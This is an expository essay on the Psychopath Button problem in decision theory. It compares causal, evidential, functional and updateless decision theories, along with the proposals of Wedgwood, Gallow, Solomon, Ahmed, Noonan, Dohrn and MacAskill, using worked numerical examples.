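Wedgwood points out a serious problem with using an average as the benchmark. You could always do something dreadful, like giving all your money to the politician you most despise. If the average includes such options, they lower the benchmark and can reverse the ranking of the sensible ones.

A variant of the button case shows this, though the example is not Wedgwood's. Suppose there is a second button worth −1,000 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and that pressing it is just as strong a sign of psychopathy as pressing the first. The benchmark for a psychopath drops from −50 to about −367, so the first button is now about 267 above it. The first button scores about 240, the second about −570 and refraining about −6.7. Under this rule, Johnny should therefore press the first button, merely because a worse one is also available.

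Wedgwood replies by excluding options that you are virtually certain you will never choose and options that another option weakly dominates, meaning that the other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The first button weakly dominates the second, so the second is excluded and Johnny should refrain. Wedgwood justifies excluding dominated options on the grounds that they do worse than the options that dominate them wherever the benchmark lies.

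This exclusion isn't obviously justified when the dominated option is as good as the other in some states. Game theorists generally allow equilibria in which players use weakly dominated strategies. The exclusion also doesn't remove the underlying problem. Suppose Johnny has nine identical buttons, each with the payoffs of the original. None dominates another, so all nine count. The benchmark is −90 if he is a psychopath and 9 if he isn't. Pressing any of them scores 0.9 × −10 + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9 and refraining scores −9, so by Wedgwood's rule he should press. Wedgwood could count identical buttons as one option, but they would be nine different options again if each was slightly worse for psychopaths than the last and slightly better for everyone else.

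Wedgwood also suggests a more elaborate procedure, in which the agent uses the average of every possible group of the remaining options as a benchmark, discards any option that is never the best, and repeats. As stated, this permits pressing even in the original case, because the group can consist of pressing alone. When Johnny uses that benchmark, pressing scores 0 and refraining scores −10. Wedgwood offers both procedures tentatively and says the matter needs more work.

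Ahmed's second button, B, which carries a fee but isn't evidence of psychopathy, also raises a problem for excluding dominated options. Suppose the fee is 1 and Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath, given that he presses B, is 0.01. If he can only press B or do nothing, pressing B has an expected gain of 0.01 × −101 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.9, and Wedgwood's rule favours it. If the original button, A, is also available, the rule excludes B, because A is better by the amount of the fee whether or not Johnny is a psychopath. The rule then favours doing nothing over A, so Johnny gives up a good option because of the addition of a button he won't press.

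This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not reverse your ranking of the first two. Wedgwood accepts the violation. He argues that choosing from three options is a different situation from choosing between two, and that you need a ranking only for the situation you are in. But he also wants to exclude insane options, because their availability shouldn't affect what it is rational to choose. He therefore needs a principled distinction between options that may affect a ranking and options that may not, and because B is dominated, it seems to be one that may not.

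Wedgwood also responds to an objection from Rachael Briggs, who compares options to both voters and candidates. Option A "votes for" option B if B has a higher expected utility than A, supposing you choose A. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more candidates from voters' rankings can satisfy a few reasonable-looking conditions at once, and Briggs applies a similar result to decisions. One of the conditions, the Pareto principle, requires the method to rank one candidate above another if every voter does. Wedgwood sees no reason to accept this for decisions. On his theory, only how strongly each option supports itself matters.

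### Gallow's pairwise comparisons

Gallow uses the comparison with voting to build a theory that compares options in pairs, rather than averaging over all of them, and ranks the results by strength. In the example with the −1,000 button, refraining beats the first button by 79 (−10 against −89) and the second by 889. An option that beats each of the others always comes first on his theory, so Johnny refrains. Gallow also proves that adding a copy of an option never changes how the others rank, so nine identical buttons make no difference.

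But pairwise preferences can form a cycle. With Ahmed's buttons, doing nothing beats A by 79, B beats doing nothing by 16.9, and A beats B by 2. Gallow reports that Barnett accepts cyclic preferences in such cases, but Gallow himself thinks they are irrational. He considers the preferences from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a cycle, a method he adapts from a voting system designed by Nicolaus Tideman. Here he would strike out the preference for A over B, so Johnny should press B and pay the fee.

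That answer is attractive, but it means choosing an act that is certain to be worse than another available act. It also violates Briggs's version of the Pareto principle, since A is better than B whichever act Johnny supposes he will choose. Many causal decision theorists adopted their theory because they thought nobody should knowingly take less money.

Gallow defends choosing a dominated act with another case from Spencer and Wells. You point at a black or a white box and receive its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she thinks you won't point at. She is always right about people who point with their left hand, but no better than chance about people who point with their right. Pointing with your right hand costs a small fee, so it always leaves you slightly worse off than pointing at the same box with your left. But everyone who uses their left hand gets nothing, while using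 your right gives you an even chance of $100. Most of the appeal of never choosing a dominated act comes from cases where the better act is a sensible choice. Here, choosing to point with your left hand would make you certain that the other box held the money.

### Is it only risk aversion?

Solomon thinks a causal decision theorist can explain the reluctance to press without using conditional credences. He relies on Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which allows people to give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant. To value a choice with two possible outcomes, you start with the value of the worse one and add the difference between the two values, multiplied by a function of the better one's probability. Solomon squares the probability. He sets the value of pressing at −1,000 for a psychopath and 100 for anyone else, with a credence of 0.05 in being a psychopath. Pressing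 is worth 45 under ordinary CDT, but −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25 under the risk-averse version, so Paul should refrain.

This depends heavily on the figures. With Arntzenius's figures, Johnny's credence that he is not a psychopath is 0.99, and the same risk-averse formula values pressing at −100 + 110 × 0.99² = 7.8, barely less than the original 8.9. Deliberation doesn't change the answer much, and pressing is still permissible. Pressing and refraining are equally good when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is about 0.047, which means his credence that he will press is about 5% instead of 10%.

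Solomon gets a firmer result because he assumes that 5% of people who refrain are psychopaths. Pressing is then risky even for someone certain that they will refrain, so a sufficiently risk-averse person will be content to refrain. Once Johnny is certain that he will refrain, he sees no risk in pressing, so pressing looks better to him however risk-averse he is.

Solomon also leaves open whether risk aversion of this kind is rational. If it is, he thinks causal decision theorists should build it into CDT, and if it isn't, they can dismiss the intuition against pressing as a familiar mistake. Either way, he says, a rule that always forbade pressing would be irrational, because people reasonably accept small risks of death for a large enough benefit.

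We could test whether risk aversion explains people's choices by comparing Johnny's button with one that has the same payoffs but kills its user at random one time in a hundred. Risk-averse CDT values both at 7.8. Someone who would press the random button but not Johnny's must be responding to what pressing reveals about the person pressing.

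## What the case shows about evidential and functional decision theory

EDT values pressing at −89 and refraining at 0, so it implies that Johnny should refrain. Most people want this answer, but EDT can reach it for a bad reason. Suppose instead that pressing the button kills nobody and wins Johnny a prize worth 10. Pressing is still a sign of psychopathy, and someone else will kill all psychopaths tomorrow whatever Johnny does. He gains 10 by pressing whether or not he is a psychopath. But EDT values pressing at 0.9 × −90 + 0.1 × 10 = −80 and refraining at 0, so it implies that he should turn down the prize. EDT treats a button that would only reveal that he is going to die much like one that would kill him, so its answer to Egan's case is weak evidence in its favour.

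### Does taking both boxes commit you to pressing?

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, EDT values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, whereas CDT recommends taking both.

Arif Ahmed thinks anyone who accepts CDT's answer here should accept its answer to the button too. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012) defends pressing by means of button B, which carries a small fee but isn't evidence of psychopathy. With the figures that Schwarz uses, the three options are:

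| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A (Egan's button) | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

B is better than doing nothing and A is better than B, so by transitivity A is better than doing nothing. The choice between A and B is a version of Newcomb's problem, because A is better by 1 whether or not Johnny is a psychopath, but pressing A is evidence that he is one. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore prefer A to B.

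To take both boxes and still refuse to press, you have to give up transitivity, and Ahmed thinks giving it up is untenable. If you prefer B to A instead, you have already rejected CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, so Egan's button adds nothing to the case against the theory. Ahmed doesn't defend CDT in general, and his Random Coin case is one of the main objections to it.

The choice among all three options illustrates Schwarz's reply that A's value depends on what else Johnny can do. With all three available, Johnny should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.1, so A is worth 0 and B is worth −1. B is now worse than doing nothing, although it was better when A wasn't available. Johnny's preferences are transitive within any one state of belief, but Ahmed's argument combines preferences from different states of belief.

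Schwarz also finds the choice between A and B odd. If Johnny has to press one of the buttons, the psychopaths will die either way, so it is unclear why avoiding a small fee would be a sign of psychopathy. The correlation makes sense only if psychopaths tend to follow causal decision theory.

This reply works for causal decision theorists who accept equilibrium, but they must then say that pressing is permissible. Anyone who wants CDT to forbid pressing and recommend taking both boxes will find Ahmed's argument harder to answer.

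### Noonan runs the argument backwards

In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Noonan uses the form of Ahmed's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Noonan argues that if taking both boxes is rational, so is pressing the button, and that since pressing isn't rational, taking both boxes isn't either.

Noonan's main example is Newcomb's Firebomb, another of Egan's cases. The opaque box certainly contains a million dollars, and the transparent box contains $1,000. If the predictor foresaw that you would take both, he has rigged the transparent box so that opening it burns the million. Taking both will almost certainly leave you with $1,000.

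To connect this case with Newcomb's problem, Noonan first replaces the $1,000 with $900 and removes the predictor. The chance that the $900 box is rigged is less than one in 200 million, so everyone would open it. In his next version, you must take the million together with either a $900 box or a $1,000 box. If the predictor foresaw that you would choose the $1,000, he has rigged both smaller boxes. You will still be $100 better off with the $1,000, so you should choose it if you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

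Now you may also take the million alone. Noonan argues that adding the $900 is still better than taking the million alone, and adding the $1,000 is still better than adding the $900. Removing the $900 box then leaves Newcomb's Firebomb, and removing an inferior option can't make the $1,000 box a bad choice.

But Noonan thinks it is plainly a bad choice. In Newcomb's problem, you can say in advance that taking both boxes will get you more than taking one would, whatever the predictor did. You can't say this in the Firebomb, and Johnny can't say it about pressing. The only aim that could justify pressing is to survive in a world without psychopaths, and he is almost certain that this won't happen whatever he does, because the psychopaths live if he refrains and he probably dies if he presses.

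This explanation weakens Noonan's own argument. If the usual reason for taking both boxes doesn't apply to the Firebomb or the button, a causal decision theorist has a reason to treat them differently from Newcomb's problem. Noonan's only remaining argument against doing so is the three-option step, and he concedes in a footnote that this step looks different to someone who expects to choose the $1,000 box. As in Schwarz's objection, she must think that both smaller boxes are rigged, and so that taking the million alone would be better than adding the $900.

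Both arguments rely on the premise that pressing the button is rational if and only if taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is. Which way to argue from this premise depends on whether you are more confident that you should take both boxes or that you should not press. If you are equally confident of both, you have a reason to doubt the premise.

### Does EDT still refrain if Paul knows his own urges?

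Even if the button counts against CDT, EDT still recommends that Susan give up smoking. The tickle defence removes this problem by assuming that she has already noticed the desire her lesion produces, but it also changes EDT's answer in the button case. Suppose Johnny can notice whatever urge psychopathy gives people to press, and let t be his credence that he is a psychopath once he has taken that urge into account. Pressing then gives him no further evidence about whether he is one, so EDT and CDT both value pressing at 10 − 110t. If he notices no such urge and t stays at 0.01, both theories value pressing at 8.9 and recommend it.

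A defender of EDT therefore can't assume that Susan knows her own mind and Johnny doesn't. They may differ in this, since a craving for cigarettes is easier to notice than psychopathy. But the defence also fails in cases that involve no urge. One of these, XOR Blackmail, is the reason Soares and Levinstein reject EDT. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites. If it does, they will cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

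If you pay, you can infer that you have no termites, so EDT values paying at −$1,000. If you refuse, you can infer that you do have them, so EDT values refusing at −$1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying doesn't affect whether you have termites.

Huw Price defends EDT in a different way, and Dohrn's *Egan and Agents* tests his defence on the button. Price's example is Coco, who loves chocolate and gets migraines. The early stage of a migraine makes people eat chocolate, but chocolate doesn't cause migraines. Price argues that if Coco abstained purely to avoid bad news, his abstaining would have a different cause from other people's, so it wouldn't be evidence that he was free of migraine, and he may as well eat the chocolate.

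Dohrn worries that the same reasoning would let Paul press. If Paul refrains in order to avoid learning that he is a psychopath, his refraining isn't good evidence that he is not one. Dohrn replies that Paul still knows he won't be killed if he doesn't press, whatever his motives. For Johnny, refraining is worth 0 whether or not he is a psychopath, so he doesn't need to know what refraining reveals about him. EDT still recommends refraining as long as pressing remains strong evidence of psychopathy.

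### Dohrn's repair

Dohrn wants a version of EDT on which Coco may eat chocolate but Paul should not press the button. He starts with a feature that an agent's act is evidence of but doesn't affect, and asks whether EDT would mislead the agent if they had the feature, and whether it would if they lacked it. Whether or not Coco has a migraine coming, EDT exaggerates the difference between eating and abstaining. Paul isn't misled in the same way, because if he is a psychopath, EDT correctly treats pressing as fatal to him.

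When EDT fails the test, Dohrn replaces the agent's conditional credences with "fictive" ones, which must be the same for every act and by default are the average of the originals. In his example, Coco's credence that he has a migraine coming is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he abstains, so the fictive credence is 0.55 for both acts. A migraine is worth −100 and the chocolate 1. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is likewise 0.9 if he presses the button and 0.2 if he doesn't. Being a psychopath is worth −10 to him in itself, being killed −100, and surviving the other psychopaths 20.

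| | Ordinary EDT | Dohrn's EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Coco eats chocolate | −89 | −54 |
| Coco abstains | −20 | −55 |
| Paul presses | −97 | −51.5 |
| Paul refrains | −2 | −5.5 |

The repair gives both intuitive answers. For Johnny, the average of 0.9 and 0 is 0.45, so pressing is worth 10 − 110 × 0.45 = −39.5, and he should not press the button.

But the average depends on how many acts there are. Suppose Johnny can refrain in nine ways, such as sitting down, leaving or reading a book, each of which would prove that he isn't a psychopath. The average over all ten acts is 0.09, and pressing is then worth 0.1, so he should press merely because there are more ways of not pressing. Wedgwood's benchmark has a similar problem with multiple buttons.

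Dohrn allows alternatives to the simple average. An agent who fears the worst may give more weight to the higher credence, so Paul could use 0.9 for both acts. This would restore the answer that he should not press, but Dohrn gives no exact rule for when to do it. He also rejects the most obvious choice, the agent's unconditional credence, partly because it would make Paul press. A modified EDT can therefore fit both intuitions, but it relies partly on them to set the credences.

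### Hedging between CDT and EDT

Perhaps no single theory has to explain why people would smoke but not press. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that a rational person should take account of her uncertainty about which decision theory is right. She might do this by weighting each theory's value for an act by her credence in that theory.

Suppose Johnny's credence in EDT is q and the rest is in CDT. Pressing is then worth −89q + 8.9(1 − q), which is negative whenever q is above 1/11. He should refrain even if he is 90% confident in CDT, because the loss from pressing under EDT is ten times the gain under CDT. In Susan's case, on Schwarz's utilities, EDT favours abstaining by 5 and CDT favours smoking by 1, so she should smoke if her credence in EDT is below 1/6. Someone whose credence in EDT is between 1/11 and 1/6 should therefore smoke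 but not press.

This explains both intuitions without a new decision theory, and it predicts that they change with the stakes. More people would want Susan to abstain if she barely cared about smoking and the lesion led to a much worse death. But with these figures, the explanation works only if people's credence in EDT is between about 9% and 17%. It also assumes that the two theories' values are on a common scale, and that even people who have never heard of EDT give it some weight.

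On this view, refusing to press is compatible with CDT being correct, since the refusal may simply reflect doubt about CDT. MacAskill thinks that taking this uncertainty seriously provides strong new arguments for preferring CDT to EDT.

### How functional decision theory treats the button

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Soares and Levinstein's alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision algorithm, the procedure that turns your beliefs and preferences into an act. You take into account everything that would be different if that output were different, whether or not the output causes it. Soares and Levinstein call this relation subjunctive dependence.

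A prisoner's dilemma illustrates how functional decision theory (FDT) differs from causal decision theory (CDT). Two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In this version, your opponent is your psychological twin, in another room. CDT recommends defecting, since you can't causally affect her choice. FDT recommends cooperating, because she runs the same algorithm on the same information, so if yours returned "cooperate", hers would too.

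The formula for FDT looks like that for CDT, with a different supposition:

FDT: U(A) = Σ P(state, if the algorithm's output were A) × v(state and A)

EDT treats the correlations in Newcomb's problem and XOR Blackmail alike, while FDT distinguishes them. You should take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast depends on your algorithm, but you shouldn't pay in XOR Blackmail because whether you have termites doesn't depend on it.

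Functional decision theory's verdict on the button depends on what psychopathy is. Soares and Levinstein prefer to define psychopaths as people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. On this reading, a person's decision algorithm determines whether they are a psychopath, because it determines how they would act. If Johnny's algorithm returned "press", he would be a psychopath and pressing would be worth −100. If it returned "refrain", he would get 0. He should therefore refrain, because "if I pressed it, I'd be a psychopath".

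FDT gives a very different answer to the Murder Lesion. A lesion can't change FDT's output for given inputs, because FDT is a fixed mathematical function. Soares and Levinstein therefore suppose that the lesion sometimes bypasses the agent's deliberation. In their model, her action is hard-wired with probability y, and she follows FDT with probability 1 − y. The lesion makes her more likely to have wiring for shooting than for abstaining, but y is the same with or without it.

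When hard-wiring determines the agent's choice, FDT's output makes no difference. When FDT determines it, she is no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion, so her chance of having it is 0.2. With Joyce's utilities, shooting then has an expected utility of 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and abstaining has an expected utility of 0. FDT determines her choice only 1 − y of the time, so an output of "shoot" adds 2(1 − y) to her overall expected utility. This is positive unless FDT never determines her choice, so FDT recommends shooting in every other case.

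The model doesn't fit Joyce's version of the case if the whole population follows FDT. Joyce's rates of shooting are 80% with the lesion and 10% without it, which add up to 90%. In the model, hard-wired shooters contribute y to this sum and people who follow FDT contribute 2(1 − y), so the total is 2 − y, which can't be less than 100%. The rates fit if people who aren't hard-wired abstain and y is 0.9. But then an agent who shoots because of FDT is unlike the people the statistics come from.

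Soares and Levinstein admit in a footnote that the button could have the same structure, if psychopathy partly controls what people do rather than consisting in what they do. They don't calculate the result for this version, but Johnny's figures are enough to do so. His chance of being a psychopath when FDT decides is 0.01, so an output of "press" adds 8.9(1 − y), and FDT recommends pressing.

Arntzenius's figures make it very unlikely that Johnny is in control of his actions. They imply that one person in 90 presses and that a tenth of those who press are not psychopaths, so only about 0.11% of non-psychopaths press. If every non-psychopath in control of his actions follows FDT and presses, at most 0.11% of them can be in control. Hard-wiring must then determine what they do about 99.9% of the time, and FDT recommends pressing, with an expected gain of about 0.01.

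FDT therefore recommends refraining if psychopathy is a disposition and pressing if it is a condition of the brain. Most people reject pressing without asking which it is, so FDT doesn't explain their intuition unless they assume it is a disposition. Some probably do, and this would help explain why Egan found more agreement about the button than about the Murder Lesion. A better test would be to tell people that a brain lesion present from birth causes psychopathy, and see whether they become willing to press.

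In the later journal version, published in 2020, Soares and Levinstein call the problem cases for CDT and EDT "counterexamples" instead of "fatal counterexamples". They kept both of Egan's cases in the manuscript, along with the claim that FDT handles the Murder Lesion correctly once the details are filled in.

A more basic difficulty is that FDT requires an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that there is no full theory of this, or of how similar two algorithms must be to count as linked. FDT also has few academic supporters. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes a critic's joke that there is at most one, and its author, a published decision theorist, counts himself as another. He grants that FDT may be underdefined but thinks better-defined variants can do what it was meant to do.

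### Why would only a psychopath press?

Egan doesn't say what connects psychopathy with pressing the button. Arntzenius's figures give the strength of the connection but not its mechanism, and the mechanism can matter even for CDT and EDT.

If psychopaths press because they don't mind killing, Johnny may be able to notice this attitude in himself, as in the tickle defence. If psychopathy instead impairs reasoning, he may be unable to follow good advice, though a theory can still evaluate what he does. Alternatively, anyone who presses the button might thereby count as a psychopath. Pressing would then cause his death, and CDT would recommend refraining, as EDT and FDT do. Egan rules out this possibility by stipulating that pressing doesn't make Paul a psychopath, but FDT's preferred reading comes close to it by making psychopathy depend on what Paul would do.

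Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which FDT generalises, needs the same information. An updateless agent chooses the policy, covering every situation she might face, that would have looked best before she knew which situation she was in. Nobody seems to have published a detailed analysis of the button using this theory. Anyone writing one would first have to decide whether a policy of pressing would make Johnny a psychopath or merely be more common among psychopaths.
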